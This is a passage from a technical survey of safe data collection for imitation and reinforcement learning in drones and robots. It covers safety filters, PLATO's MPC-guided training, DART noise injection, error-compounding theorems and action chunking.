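Allowing for larger errors shrinks the set of states the filter accepts. If engineers assume the drone can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance at 6 metres per second rises from 6 metres to 9. In the woodland, where the next trunk in its path was 9 metres ahead on average, the filter would rarely let the learner fly that fast.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this effect in a simulated quadrotor flying a vertical loop below a ceiling. The quadrotor flew more conservatively under methods with certificates or filters. Under methods that only penalised violations, it either strayed far from the loop or broke through the ceiling. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) takes a stricter approach to hovering by limiting the learner to a library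 of controllers that engineers have already certified. The learner then needs no filter, but it can't discover manoeuvres outside the library.

The safe set can grow during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022), a robot can explore beyond states from which it has already completed the task, as long as it can probably return to them. Each success then extends the set. This works best when returning to safety is simple. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a simulated car trained without a single violation because the filter could always stop it, which is a simpler fallback than any available to a drone in forward flight.

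### What the learner learns behind a filter

Data collected with a safety filter depend on both the learner and the filter. When the filter changes an action, many reinforcement-learning algorithms have to record the action the learner proposed with the result of the action the machine executed. If the learner commands full speed toward a wall and the filter brakes, the record shows a full-speed command followed by a safe stop. Training does not discourage that command unless the reward includes a penalty for being corrected.

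Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then switched the filter off. With a small penalty, the policy's average score fell from 214 to 31, out of a possible 250. With a penalty ten times as large, it stayed at 211, but the scores varied widely and the policy still broke limits. *CBF-RL* (2025) also found that policies trained only behind a filter did markedly worse without it, while policies that also had a safety term in their reward could reach the goal without the filter.

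*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the safety filter's behaviour into the policy so that small drones can fly without the filter. In simulation with three drones and four obstacles, its standard version had no collisions. With sixteen drones and two obstacles, a setting it had not trained for, the collision rate was 7%.

Imitation learning has the same difficulty. If an expert labels the states that a filtered learner reaches, the data can include, for example, a drone that is slightly too close to a tree trunk, but not one that has gone beyond the filter's limit. The data match what the learner will encounter later if the filter stays on after training, but if engineers remove it, the learner can again reach states for which it has no examples.

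## Can the expert stay in control and still visit the learner's states?

The expert can choose every action and still move the machine towards the states the learner would reach. It starts from its own preferred action and shifts it towards the learner's where this barely worsens performance, whereas a safety filter starts from the learner's action and changes it as little as possible. Kahn and colleagues built PLATO (Policy Learning using Adaptive Trajectory Optimization) on this idea. Their expert is an MPC algorithm, so unlike a human pilot, it can include the learner's proposed action in the cost function it minimises.

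### A forerunner that needed resets

In *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to fly a simulated 1.5 kg quadrotor from laser range readings. MPC did all the flying during training, using the drone's exact position and speed, and the network learned from MPC's actions. MPC minimised an objective with two main terms. One kept the drone near a route planned beforehand, and the other penalised actions that the current network was unlikely to take.

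MPC plans the drone's position and speed several steps ahead, but the network's actions depend on laser readings. Predicting those readings would require a model of the sensor and its surroundings, which Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid. They instead fitted a simple approximation of the network to earlier flights along each route. Because each approximation holds only close to its route, the drone has to start from the same few positions repeatedly. They used 18 starting positions in front of a pillar and 6 in a straight hallway, with four flights from each position in each of five rounds, for a total of 360 flights for the pillar and 120 for the hallway.

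Outside a simulator, each of these resets means carrying the drone back and putting every other moving object back where it started. Kahn and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to get through a crowd, where everyone would have to walk the same paths in every attempt.

The experiments also showed that replanning protects the drone from errors in its model. Zhang and colleagues gave the rotors on one side of the drone an 8% speed error that the model didn't include. When the drone followed a precomputed controller without replanning, it crashed 46 times in the pillar task and 76 times in the hallway. With the full method, it didn't crash in either task. It also had no training crashes when the drone was 50 grams heavier than modelled, or when the team rounded every model parameter to one digit.

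### Two plans at every step

PLATO needs neither a planned route nor resets. It repeats four steps throughout a flight:

1. The computer feeds the current sensor readings to the learner and notes which action it would take. The drone doesn't execute this action.
2. MPC finds the acting policy π that minimises J(π) + λ · KL(π ‖ learner).
3. The drone executes an action drawn from that policy.
4. MPC plans again without the KL term, and the computer stores the resulting action as the label for the sensor readings.

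After each round, the learner trains on all the data so far.

J is the expected cost of the task from the current state on, including penalties for flying too close to obstacles. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two policies' action distributions are in the current state, and is zero when they are the same. The number λ sets how much weight this difference gets relative to the task cost. With λ = 0, the expert minimises only J, and PLATO is behaviour cloning. As λ grows without limit, the acting policy copies the learner, and PLATO becomes DAgger with pure execution.

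The KL term applies only to the current step, for which the sensor readings are already available. MPC therefore never has to predict what the learner would do later, and the drone doesn't have to repeat its routes. In principle, it could explore a building continuously under the expert's control.

Step 4 matters because the action in step 3 is a compromise. A learner that trained on the compromises would partly copy its own mistakes. He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, use such compromises as labels on purpose, to help a learner that can't yet reproduce the expert's best actions. Their label is the action a that maximises

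λ_i · score(a) − L(a),

where the score is high for actions the current learner favours and L is the immediate loss. The weight λ_i shrinks from round to round, so the labels approach the expert's. Coaching makes the learning task easier, but not safer, because the learner still acts. He and colleagues tested it on choosing which measurements to buy for a classifier, where nothing can crash.

| Scheme | Who acts | Who labels |
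|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The learner, or a mixture | The expert |
| Coaching | The learner, or a mixture | The expert, adapted towards the learner |
| PLATO | The expert, adapted towards the learner | The expert |

### Following the learner only where it is cheap

A case with a single steering command shows how the compromise works. Suppose the expert's best command is u*, and a different command u raises the cost by ½q(u − u*)², so that q measures how sharply the cost rises. The learner's commands are spread around uθ with standard deviation σ, and the acting policy's commands have the same spread. The KL divergence is then (u − uθ)²/(2σ²), and the total is smallest at

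u = (q·u* + w·uθ) / (q + w), with w = λ/σ².

Let the expert's command be 0, the learner's 1 and w = 4. In open air, where a wrong command costs little, q might be 1, and the drone executes 0.8. Beside a tree, q might be 36, and it executes 0.1. A coin toss can't make this distinction:

| Scheme | Open air (q = 1) | Beside a tree (q = 36) |
|---|---|---|
| PLATO, w = 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss, β = 0.2 | 1 with probability 80%, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 80%, otherwise 0 |
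| Coin toss, β = 0.9 | 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 |

With β = 0.2, the average command matches PLATO's in open air, but beside the tree the drone makes the learner's full mistake four times out of five. Raising β to 0.9 makes the average command match PLATO's beside the tree, but then the learner rarely acts anywhere.

The difference between the two columns depends entirely on q. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compute the same quantity for a car's steering in *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*. They fix the first steering command, let MPC plan the best continuation, and measure how much the total cost rises. For a linear model with quadratic costs, q is the same in every state until the plan reaches a limit, such as the maximum steering angle. PLATO therefore deviates from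 the learner beside a tree only because MPC's cost includes the tree. If a tree is missing from the map, the drone keeps executing 0.8.

The one-variable machine from the discussion of coin tosses has no obstacles, so q is constant and PLATO averages the two policies. With equal weights, the deviation shrinks by 10% at each step, and random disturbances of size 1 give it a standard deviation of 2.3. That is twice the expert's 1.15, so the data covers a wider band of states. A coin toss with β = 0.5 gives 5.8. But this learner is unstable and on its own would deviate much further than under either method, so PLATO moves the data towards the learner's states without reaching all of them.

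For the woodland drone, this would mean approaching a trunk somewhat as the learner would, getting closer to it than a careful pilot would, and then turning away hard. The data would include the view of the trunk from that closer distance, labeled with the correct turn. It wouldn't include the view after a missed turn, which the learner will need if it keeps missing the turn but may never need if it learns to turn in time.

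The formula makes PLATO look somewhat safer than it is, because it uses a quadratic cost near obstacles. In Kahn and colleagues' experiments, the collision penalty is zero beyond a set distance from an obstacle and rises linearly within it. Suppose the penalty adds 3.5 for every unit of command towards the tree, with q = 1 and w = 4 as in open air. The drone again executes 0.1 when the learner's command is 1. But when the learner's command is 2, the drone executes 0.9, compared with 0.2 under the quadratic cost. The pull towards the learner's command grows with the size of the mistake while the push away from the tree stays the same, so with a large λ a very poor learner could still steer the drone into a trunk. A safety filter with a correct model would block that action.

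The weight w also doesn't fall when the learner is in an unfamiliar state. Kahn and colleagues use a single σ for all states, so PLATO gives the learner's action as much weight in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. PLATO responds only to the cost, unlike the gates that measure the learner's uncertainty.

### What the theorem needs

Kahn and colleagues prove that PLATO's learner can do about as well as DAgger's, although it never acts during training. Let δ be the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the expert acts from then on, the quantity called u in DAgger's guarantee. Let ε_L be the KL divergence between learner and expert on the training data, and ε_A the largest KL divergence between the acting policy and the learner in any state. The proof has four steps:

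1. Replace the expert with the learner one time step at a time, as in the proof for DAgger. The learner's extra cost is at most δ times the expected number of disagreements, counted on the states the learner reaches.
2. The data comes from the acting policy's states instead. After t steps, the two distributions of states differ by at most 2t√ε_A, so counting disagreements on the acting policy's states adds an error in proportion to this distance.
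3. On those states, the probability of a disagreement is at most √ε_L.
4. Adding up all T steps gives an extra cost of at most δT√ε_L + δT(T + 1)√ε_L√ε_A.

The second term grows with T², like the bound for behaviour cloning, unless ε_A is small. If λ is large enough to keep ε_A at most a constant multiple of 1/T², the whole bound grows only linearly with T.

With δ = 5, T = 300 and √ε_L = 0.001, the first term is 1.5. If ε_A is 1/T², or about 0.00001, the second term is also about 1.5. In the steering example with σ = 1 and w = 4, however, the KL divergence is 0.02 in open air and 0.405 beside the tree. The larger value is the one that counts, and it raises the second term to about 287, compared with a worst possible total of 300.

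Reducing the divergence to 1/T² would take w = 211 in open air and about 7,600 beside the tree. At w = 7,600, the drone beside the tree executes 0.995, almost the learner's full mistake. DAgger's mixture has much the same conflict, because its 2Tβ bound requires β below 1/T.

The second term may also be too small. It contains √ε_L because the proof assumes that the probability of disagreement is at most √ε_L in every state. That is reasonable for the states in the training data, but step 2 is about states that the learner reaches and the acting policy may not. If the learner is just as accurate there, step 1 alone gives the bound of 1.5, and λ could be zero. If it isn't, the probability of disagreement there can be as high as 1, and the second term becomes δT(T + 1)√ε_A. Even with ε_A = 1/T², that is about 1,500, five times the worst possible total. Reducing it to 1.5 would require an ε_A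 of about 10⁻¹¹.

So no single λ can give both the guarantee and protection from a poor learner. The conflict eases later in training because the KL divergence also shrinks as the learner improves. With w = 4, the divergence beside the tree falls to 1/T² once the learner's command is within about 0.005 of the expert's. PLATO can therefore keep λ fixed and still move closer to the learner as it improves, without the kind of schedule DAgger needs for β.

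In practice, Kahn and colleagues choose λ without using the theorem, so the evidence for PLATO is mostly experimental. They start at zero and raise λ until the flights' cost-function value begins to rise, which puts safety first. They found that a fairly broad range of values produced successful policies.

### Flights through a simulated canyon and forest

All of these experiments were simulated. The learner set the speeds of the four rotors directly, which is harder and riskier than the woodland drone's task of choosing a sideways velocity. The learner received the drone's orientation and motion, plus either 30 laser range readings or a camera image of 5 by 20 pixels. MPC received the drone's full state and the positions of the obstacles.

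The target speed was 6 metres a second in the canyon, which turned by up to 45 degrees every half metre, and 2 metres a second in the forest, where the trunks were one metre thick and about 2.5 metres apart. The team compared PLATO with DAgger, coaching and behaviour cloning from MPC. For each method they trained ten policies, with two minutes of flight per round, and tested every policy 20 times after each round. DAgger and coaching each had four schedules for β: the 1-then-0 schedule and three linear ones, which reached 0 by the last round, by halfway or by a quarter of the way through.

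PLATO averaged fewer than one crash per round, about the same as when MPC flew without accounting for the learner. With DAgger and coaching, crashes became frequent once β dropped, although a carefully chosen schedule for β reduced them.

PLATO's learners also improved faster, and their final flights lasted at least as long as those of the other methods. Some versions of DAgger eventually reached a similar level, after more rounds and many more crashes. On this evidence, PLATO's clearest advantage is safety during training, and its gain in the finished policy is smaller and less consistent. PLATO also clearly beat MPC-guided policy search in a separate version of the forest with resets.

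In another test, the team switched the training flights between the canyon and the forest. A policy that has trained only in the canyon can't fly in the forest, and the methods that executed the learner's actions crashed often after the switch. PLATO still averaged fewer than one crash per round. The learner's commands were just as poor, but MPC used the trees' positions to predict that following them would risk a crash. Kahn and colleagues suggest that a real drone could face the same problem on a new floor of a building where the walls are a different colour.

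This is the most convincing result for PLATO, because a schedule for β is set in advance and can't adjust to such a change. But the comparison didn't include a gate or a safety filter, either of which might have handled the switch equally well.

### What the simulations leave open

Fewer than one crash per two-minute round could still mean almost 30 crashes an hour. In the forest, that rate would mean a crash about every 240 metres, while the real woodland pilot hit something about every 80 metres among denser trees. Even three crashes an hour would be far too many for Pan and colleagues' car, which could need weeks of repairs after one. MPC alone crashed about as often, so making it follow the learner wasn't the main cause. PLATO can't be much safer than its expert, and this expert flew with random noise added to its controls and sensor readings.

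A real expert would also make mistakes that a simulated one doesn't. MPC needs a model of how the drone moves, as well as the positions of the drone and the obstacles. Kahn and colleagues propose training in a space with motion-capture cameras or a good map, and flying elsewhere with onboard sensors only. This is practical in a laboratory, but mapping every trunk and branch in a forest would take a lot of work. The method also needs an expert with an explicit cost function, so it can't use a human pilot's skill directly.

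An expert with better information can also choose actions that the learner can't infer from its own observations, as *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simulated quadrotor. The experts received the distance to every obstacle, while the learners had only a forward camera. The experts succeeded in more than 98% of flights, but learners trained with behaviour cloning succeeded in 5% and those trained with DAgger in 8%. The experts often flew towards obstacles outside the camera's view, so the learners couldn't tell from the image that they should turn. PLATO would bring the drone closer to the learner's states, but its labels could still depend on things the learner can't see.

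Messikommer and colleagues address this by changing the expert. They train it by reinforcement learning and subtract the KL divergence between expert and learner from its reward. The expert then learned to point the camera in the direction of flight, and the learner's success rate rose to 46%. It was already 38% without the KL terms, so most of the gain came from other changes, such as having both networks share their final layer. As in PLATO, the learner doesn't act during training. But the KL term makes this expert avoid states where the learner would be wrong, while PLATO's expert flies somewhat like the learner even in those states and so collects corrections.

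### A real quadrotor and its adapted supervisor

In *Sample Efficient Learning of Path Following and Obstacle Avoidance Behavior for Quadrotors*, Stevšić, Nägeli and colleagues (2019) applied an idea close to PLATO's to a real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2. The drone had to follow a rough route and steer around obstacles not accounted for in the route. An MPC supervisor demonstrated this on 12 short paths, some returning to the route and others passing 1.5 metres from a pole.

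Training alternated between flights in which the supervisor flew the example path as well as it could and flights in which an adapted supervisor balanced staying on that path against acting as the learner would. The original supervisor computed the labels for both kinds of flight afterward.

Stevšić and colleagues changed PLATO's method in two ways to make exploration safer. PLATO compares only the current action with the learner's, but their supervisor simulates the learner over the whole planning horizon and compares the resulting states. This requires predicting the learner's sensor readings, which they could do because they knew where the obstacles were. They also penalised distance from a path they knew to be clear, so the size of the penalty, K_c, controlled how far the drone could stray. A small K_c corresponds to a large λ in PLATO.

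| Who flies in the exploring flights | Error in training | Error in testing | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unfinished learner | – | – | In training |
| Adapted supervisor, K_c = 0.1 | 2.75 | 1.99 | In testing |
| Adapted supervisor, K_c = 10 | 1.38 | 0.84 | None |
| Adapted supervisor, K_c = 25 | 1.02 | 2.55 | In testing |

The errors measure how far the drone strayed from the example path in training and from the correct path in testing. When the partly trained learner flew the drone, training failed altogether. The most cautious supervisor stayed closest to the path in training, but its learner did worst in testing, presumably because it had seen too few recoveries. Allowing too much freedom also produced a poor policy. The table shows that K_c can be set too high or too low, but three values aren't enough to tell how wide the good range is.

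The type of supervisor also mattered. A conventional MPC supervisor follows a timetable, so it can give different commands for the same position depending on whether the drone is early or late. The learner isn't given the time, so these labels appear contradictory in its training data. Stevšić and colleagues' supervisor follows a path without a timetable. In a simulated obstacle course, a learner trained by this supervisor flew 183 metres on average before a collision, compared with 42 metres for one trained by the conventional supervisor.

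On the real drone, the team placed three obstacles along a circular route. The learner completed every run without a collision and also avoided slow-moving people. These results are encouraging, but the test was much easier than flying through a forest. A motion-capture system tracked the drone, and a computer calculated the laser readings from the known positions of the obstacles, so the learner never used a real range sensor. The drone's own software turned the learner's commands into rotor speeds. The method also assumed that the space around each example path was clear, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory.

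### Planners and learners since 2025

Recent reinforcement learning often gives control to a planner while a policy learns from the data. Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, describe a family of such methods in which the learner maximises

Q − λ · KL(learner ‖ planner),

where Q is the expected future reward. The formula resembles PLATO's, but it pulls the learner towards the planner. The learner mainly suggests plans and helps estimate what happens after the planning horizon. If it drifts away from the planner, those estimates concern actions that the planner never tries, and they become unreliable. Intermediate values of λ worked better than either ignoring the planner or simply copying it.

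Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, point out that the learner also influences the planner, which uses the learner's suggestions and the learned estimates of future reward. Their planner therefore lowers its estimate for a plan when several networks give differing estimates of the reward that would follow the plan's last step. Together with two other changes, this raised the average score on a difficult balancing task for a simulated humanoid from 98 to 387 (standard deviation 255), but scores fell on some other tasks.

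These methods don't make real training safe in the way PLATO is meant to. Their planners learn their model of the machine from the same data, so in the first flights a plan may be no better than a guess. Boyalakuntla and colleagues ran their method on a real robot arm, which fitted a wrench onto a nut, but they did all the training in simulation.

Vu and colleagues return to an MPC expert with a known model, but they let the learner act. Before each round, their algorithm checks whether a Lyapunov function can certify the new policy as stable. If it fails, the algorithm changes the policy's weights until it passes, before letting it drive. The MPC expert labels the states the policy reaches. The team tested the resulting controllers on a small car on an indoor track.

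This approach collects data in the learner's own states without a compromise over λ, but it works only for policies that a computer can certify. The certificate covers a linear model of the car and a network that takes the car's position and heading errors as inputs. It doesn't cover the camera software that estimates those errors. It guarantees that deviations eventually die out, but the car could still leave the road before they do.

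*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) keeps the expert in control and does not use the learner to collect data. It uses MPC to find the disturbances that would push the expert closest to danger.

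## Can disturbing the expert replace running the learner?

Unlike PLATO, noise injection also works with a human expert. At each step the expert chooses a command, a computer adds a random disturbance, and the machine executes the sum. The computer records the expert's undisturbed command as the label:

executed action = expert's action + noise, label = expert's action.

Suppose a pilot is flying past a tree and the noise pushes the drone towards it. The pilot steers back, which adds an image of a trunk that is slightly too close, labelled with the right correction, to the training data without the learner ever flying.

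On the one-variable machine used earlier, injected noise widens the range of deviations in the data, but they can't grow without limit because the expert halves any deviation at each step. Noise of size 1.7 doubles the expert's usual standard deviation to 2.3, the same spread PLATO reached with equal weights.

### Fitting the noise to the learner's mistakes

With too little noise, the data are much the same as in behaviour cloning. With too much, they cover states that the learner will never visit, and the machine may crash. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, make the noise resemble the learner's own errors. The name stands for Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories, and the method works in rounds:

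1. The expert gives demonstrations with the current level of noise, which may be zero at first.
2. The learner trains on all the data so far.
3. On demonstrations held out from training, a computer compares the learner's commands with the expert's and calculates Σ̂, the average of (learner − expert)(learner − expert)ᵀ. This matrix describes how large the errors are in each command and which errors occur together.
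4. In the next round, the noise has mean zero and covariance s · Σ̂. Engineers set s above 1 if they expect the learner to make larger errors when it acts alone.

Suppose a drone takes two commands, a sideways velocity and a vertical one. On four recorded states, the learner's errors in metres per second are (0.4, 0.1), (−0.4, −0.1), (0.2, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.1). Averaging the outer products of these errors gives Σ̂ = [0.10, 0.01; 0.01, 0.01]. With s = 3, the noise has covariance sΣ̂ = [0.30, 0.03; 0.03, 0.03].

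| Source of the disturbance | Sideways (standard deviation) | Vertical (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's recorded errors | 0.32 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| DART with s = 3 | 0.55 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Noise of the same total variance, equal in both directions | 0.41 m/s | 0.41 m/s |

Equal noise would shake the drone up and down more than twice as hard as DART does and would produce fewer of the sideways errors that the learner makes.

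The fitted noise is still independent from step to step, while a learner that misjudges a tree tends to repeat the mistake for as long as the tree is in view. A constant error of 0.3 metres a second moves the drone 0.3 metres off course in one second. Independent errors of the same size, at ten commands a second, partly cancel and move it only about 0.09 metres. DART's data can therefore stay closer to the expert's path than the learner will.

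Laskey and colleagues justify DART by bounding how much the learner's total error can differ between the training data and its own runs. The bound is T√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence of the learner's runs from the noisy expert's. Without noise, this divergence is infinite as soon as the learner does something that a deterministic expert would not, so adding noise always improves the bound. The bound can still be very loose. If the learner's commands have the same random spread as the noise, and the noise matches the learner's errors exactly, KL is Td/2 for a machine with d commands. For T = 300 and d = 2, the bound is then about 12 times the largest possible total error, so the case for DART has to come from experiments.

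### Simulated walkers and a real arm

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger and behaviour cloning on four simulated walking and running robots. The experts were neural networks already trained to move forward without falling. The learners saw only 50 steps from each demonstration, which made the task harder. DART's learners matched DAgger's on all four robots, while behaviour cloning did worse on two.

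During data collection, DART and DAgger differed most on the Humanoid, a simulated human figure with 17 joint commands. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran scored over 80% less than the expert. DART also needed about a third of DAgger's computing time because it retrained the learner less often.

The gap in reward probably overstates DART's advantage. DART began with 50 undisturbed demonstrations and DAgger with one, so the policies DAgger ran in the early rounds had far less training. A team worried about damaging the robot would not let a policy act after a single demonstration.

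The experiments also suggest that the amount of noise matters more than its exact shape. Noise with randomly chosen covariances did about as well as DART when its total size was right, but much larger or smaller amounts could do far worse. DART is useful because engineers seldom know the right amount in advance.

Four people taught a Toyota robot to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. Each person gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The cloned policies succeeded in 49% of trials, those trained with noise at s = 3 in 79%, and those trained with noise at s = 6 in 72%. A gain of 30 points is large, even with only four people in the test. The difference between the two noise levels could be luck, although Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators.

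### How a small error can grow when the expert is stable

In the εT² bound for behaviour cloning, ε is how often the learner's command differs from the expert's. When commands are continuous, the two almost never match exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless, even if every error is tiny. A useful analysis must instead consider whether small errors fade or grow.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even if the effect of any disturbance fades by a fixed factor at each step, both when the expert is in control and when the machine runs without feedback. They construct problems on which every smooth, deterministic learner can end up with an error on its own runs of T steps that is about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. For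 T = 300 the factor is about 2.3 million, so even a learner that is very accurate on the expert's states could reach the ceiling.

The proof uses pairs of machines that the expert's demonstrations can't tell apart. In one such pair, x and y are deviations, u and v are commands, and a prime marks the next step:

- Machine 1: x′ = 1.5x + 0.75y + u, and y′ = −0.75x + v. Its expert commands u = −1.5x − 0.75y and v = 0.75x.
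- Machine 2: x′ = −0.875x + 0.75y + u, and y′ = v. Its expert commands u = 0.875x − 0.75y and v = 0.

Both machines settle without control input, and each expert removes every deviation in one step. If all demonstrations start with x = 0, both experts command u = −0.75y and v = 0, and x stays at zero. The recordings from the two machines are therefore identical.

A learner can copy this exactly and still have to choose a command when x is not zero. If it commands u = ax − 0.75y, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a on machine 1 and by a − 0.875 on machine 2. No value of a keeps both multipliers between −1 and 1. With the best compromise, a = −0.3125, x grows in magnitude by 19% a step on either machine, or by a factor of about 5,400 after 50 steps. A learner that did nothing would be stable but would no longer be copying the expert.

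In a simulation of a problem built on this idea, the cloned policy performed worse in its own runs as training continued, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. An engineer checking only the recorded data would have missed this decline.

If the machine is unstable without feedback, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a factor of 2^T that applies to every algorithm that learns only from undisturbed demonstrations, however complicated its policies. Their construction needs more state variables as the task gets longer, at least 52 for T = 300. A rigid drone's position, attitude and motion take only 12, so the theorem doesn't prove that cloning must fail on a quadrotor.

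They also prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread out enough. Noise can provide this spread. If a disturbance pushes x to 0.1 while y is zero, the first expert's label is −0.15 and the second's is +0.0875, so a single disturbed step can be enough to distinguish the two machines.

### A guarantee from one round of data

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a more general result. The expert gives half the demonstrations undisturbed and half with random noise of size at most σ, equally strong in all directions. All labels are the undisturbed commands. The team collects these data once and never runs the learner during training. The theorem assumes that

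- the machine, the expert and the learner all respond smoothly to changes in the state, and
- under the expert's control, runs from different starting points converge exponentially, and the effect of any disturbance fades.

Then

E_run ≤ C · (T/σ²) · E_data.

E_run is the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's run from the same start, summed over T steps and capped at 1 per step. E_data is the learner's squared command error on the recorded mixture, also summed over T steps. C depends on how smooth and stable the system is, but not on T. With T = 300 and σ = 0.5, E_run is at most 1,200C times E_data. For a long task, this bound is far smaller than one that grows exponentially with T.

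The noise works because, like the learner's mistakes, it enters the machine through the commands. Suppose the expert's control multiplies one deviation by 0.9 at each step and another by 0.1. Noise of size 1 spreads the first to a standard deviation of 2.3 and the second to only 1.0. A learner's errors would build up in the same uneven way, so the data vary most where mistakes build up most. Neither the noise nor the learner's mistakes move the machine much in directions that commands barely affect. This is why Zhang and colleagues don't need to fit the noise to the learner as DART does.

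Undisturbed runs matter too, because when noise is spread over many commands at once, the total disturbance is nearly always about the same size. If an expert were trying to hold a machine at a target, the noisy demonstrations would almost never show the machine exactly on it. A learner could match all of them and still give a wrong command at the target, an error that one undisturbed run would reveal.

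The guarantee is useful only if the learner is already accurate. E_run can't exceed T, so the bound is informative only when E_data is below σ²/C. With σ = 0.5 and T = 300, the typical command error would have to be below 0.03 even if C were 1. The woodland drone's linear policy probably could not imitate its pilot that closely, with or without noise.

### Comparisons with DAgger

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two of the simulated robots that Laskey and colleagues had used, in runs of 300 steps. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the method did about as well as DAgger and DART when the noise was large enough, even though those two collected data in five rounds. Clean labels were essential, and recording the disturbed commands instead gave disastrous results. The share of undisturbed runs made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

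On the Humanoid, simple noise worked reliably, while DAgger and DART could do worse. Zhang and colleagues blame DAgger's poor rollouts and the way DART concentrates its noise. The result for simple noise seems to contradict Laskey and colleagues' earlier finding that equal noise in all directions did badly on the Humanoid, but they used noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each command. The strongest noise in the newer tests comes to about 0.06 per command, roughly a sixteenth as much if both teams scaled the commands in the same way.

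Even this noise made the Humanoid fall. The simulation stops when it falls, and Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit for the noise at the point where falls had removed about a fifth of the possible training steps. Half the runs had no noise, so if none of those ended early, the noisy runs lost about 40% of their steps. On a real humanoid, those would have been falls by an expert that could otherwise walk.

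The closest comparison to flight is a simulation of a small flapping-wing drone modelled on a monarch butterfly. K. C. and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Imitation Learning for a Flapping Wing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, used an MPC expert that needed more than 100 seconds to plan each 0.085-second wingbeat. The expert was too slow to fly the drone in real time, so a fast learner was essential. They tested each learner from 12,291 starting positions and motions, with initial errors of up to 1 on a combined scale.

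| Method | Examples before the first extra round | Computing time | Bound on the error after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,587 | 4 minutes | None: errors grew again after about 50 wingbeats |
| DAgger | 3,049 | 132 minutes | 0.0204 |
| DART | 2,012 | 131 minutes | 0.0076 |
| Constrained learning | 1,587 | 45 minutes | 0.0074 |

DAgger also needed a larger network than the other methods. When K. C. and Lee added sensor noise, DAgger's errors tended to grow over time, while those of DART and constrained learning did not. So for hovering, collecting data without giving the learner control did not lead to a worse policy.

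It is less clear that the noise explains DART's advantage over cloning. This drone was so sensitive to small changes in its commands that K. C. and Lee set s to 0.0001, which makes the noise a hundredth as large as the learner's errors. DART also had more data than cloning, and they expect cloning to do reasonably well with more than 10,000 examples. Their own method addressed cloning's main weakness on this task by training the network to give no correction when the drone was exactly where it should be, without using noise or extra flights.

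Recent work still uses noise injection, mostly in simulation. *Support2Sim* (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on 3,000 scripted demonstrations per task with DART's noise. The arm succeeded in 91% of trials on average over four tasks, but the paper did not compare this with training without noise. *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?* (2026) uses an alternative to DAgger that disturbs the state, rather than the command, while the expert balances a simulated pole or two-link pendulum. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) surveys other methods, which alter existing demonstrations and so need no disturbed runs.

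### Committing to several actions at once

Action chunking also limits growing errors, but it leaves the demonstrations unchanged. The learner predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before taking another. This stops it from reacting wrongly to its own mistakes, though it also ignores new information while it executes those actions.

Suppose a machine's deviation x follows x′ = 0.9x + u, so it fades when the action u is zero. The learner wrongly predicts that u = 0.3x will remove the deviation. If it applies this action at every step, x grows by 20% each time. If it instead plans chunks of three actions, it commands 0.3x and then two zeros, because it predicts that the deviation will be gone after the first. The deviation becomes 1.2x, then 1.08x, then 0.97x, so each chunk shrinks it slightly. With eight actions per chunk, each chunk shrinks it to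 0.57x.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for machines that are stable without feedback, fairly short chunks of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially. The proof assumes that the learner's plan would stabilise its own model of the machine, which may differ from the real one. The total error is then at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task. In a simulated tool-hanging task, slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, but very long ones reduced it.

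A machine that is unstable without feedback, however, does not correct disturbances on its own. In the one-variable machine x′ = 1.2x + u, if the learner plans ten steps at a time, the effect of a gust during the first step grows fivefold before the learner can respond, even if the plan was perfect. Planning in such chunks was disastrous on HalfCheetah for this reason. A bare quadrotor has a similar problem, because once it tilts, it does not level itself without a controller.

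Robot arms usually avoid this difficulty because a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each position in the chunk. The woodland drone's built-in stabiliser kept it level but did not keep it on a path between the trees. Some robot policies execute chunks lasting half a second to a second, and a drone flying at 6 metres a second would cover 3 to 6 metres in that time without responding to new observations.

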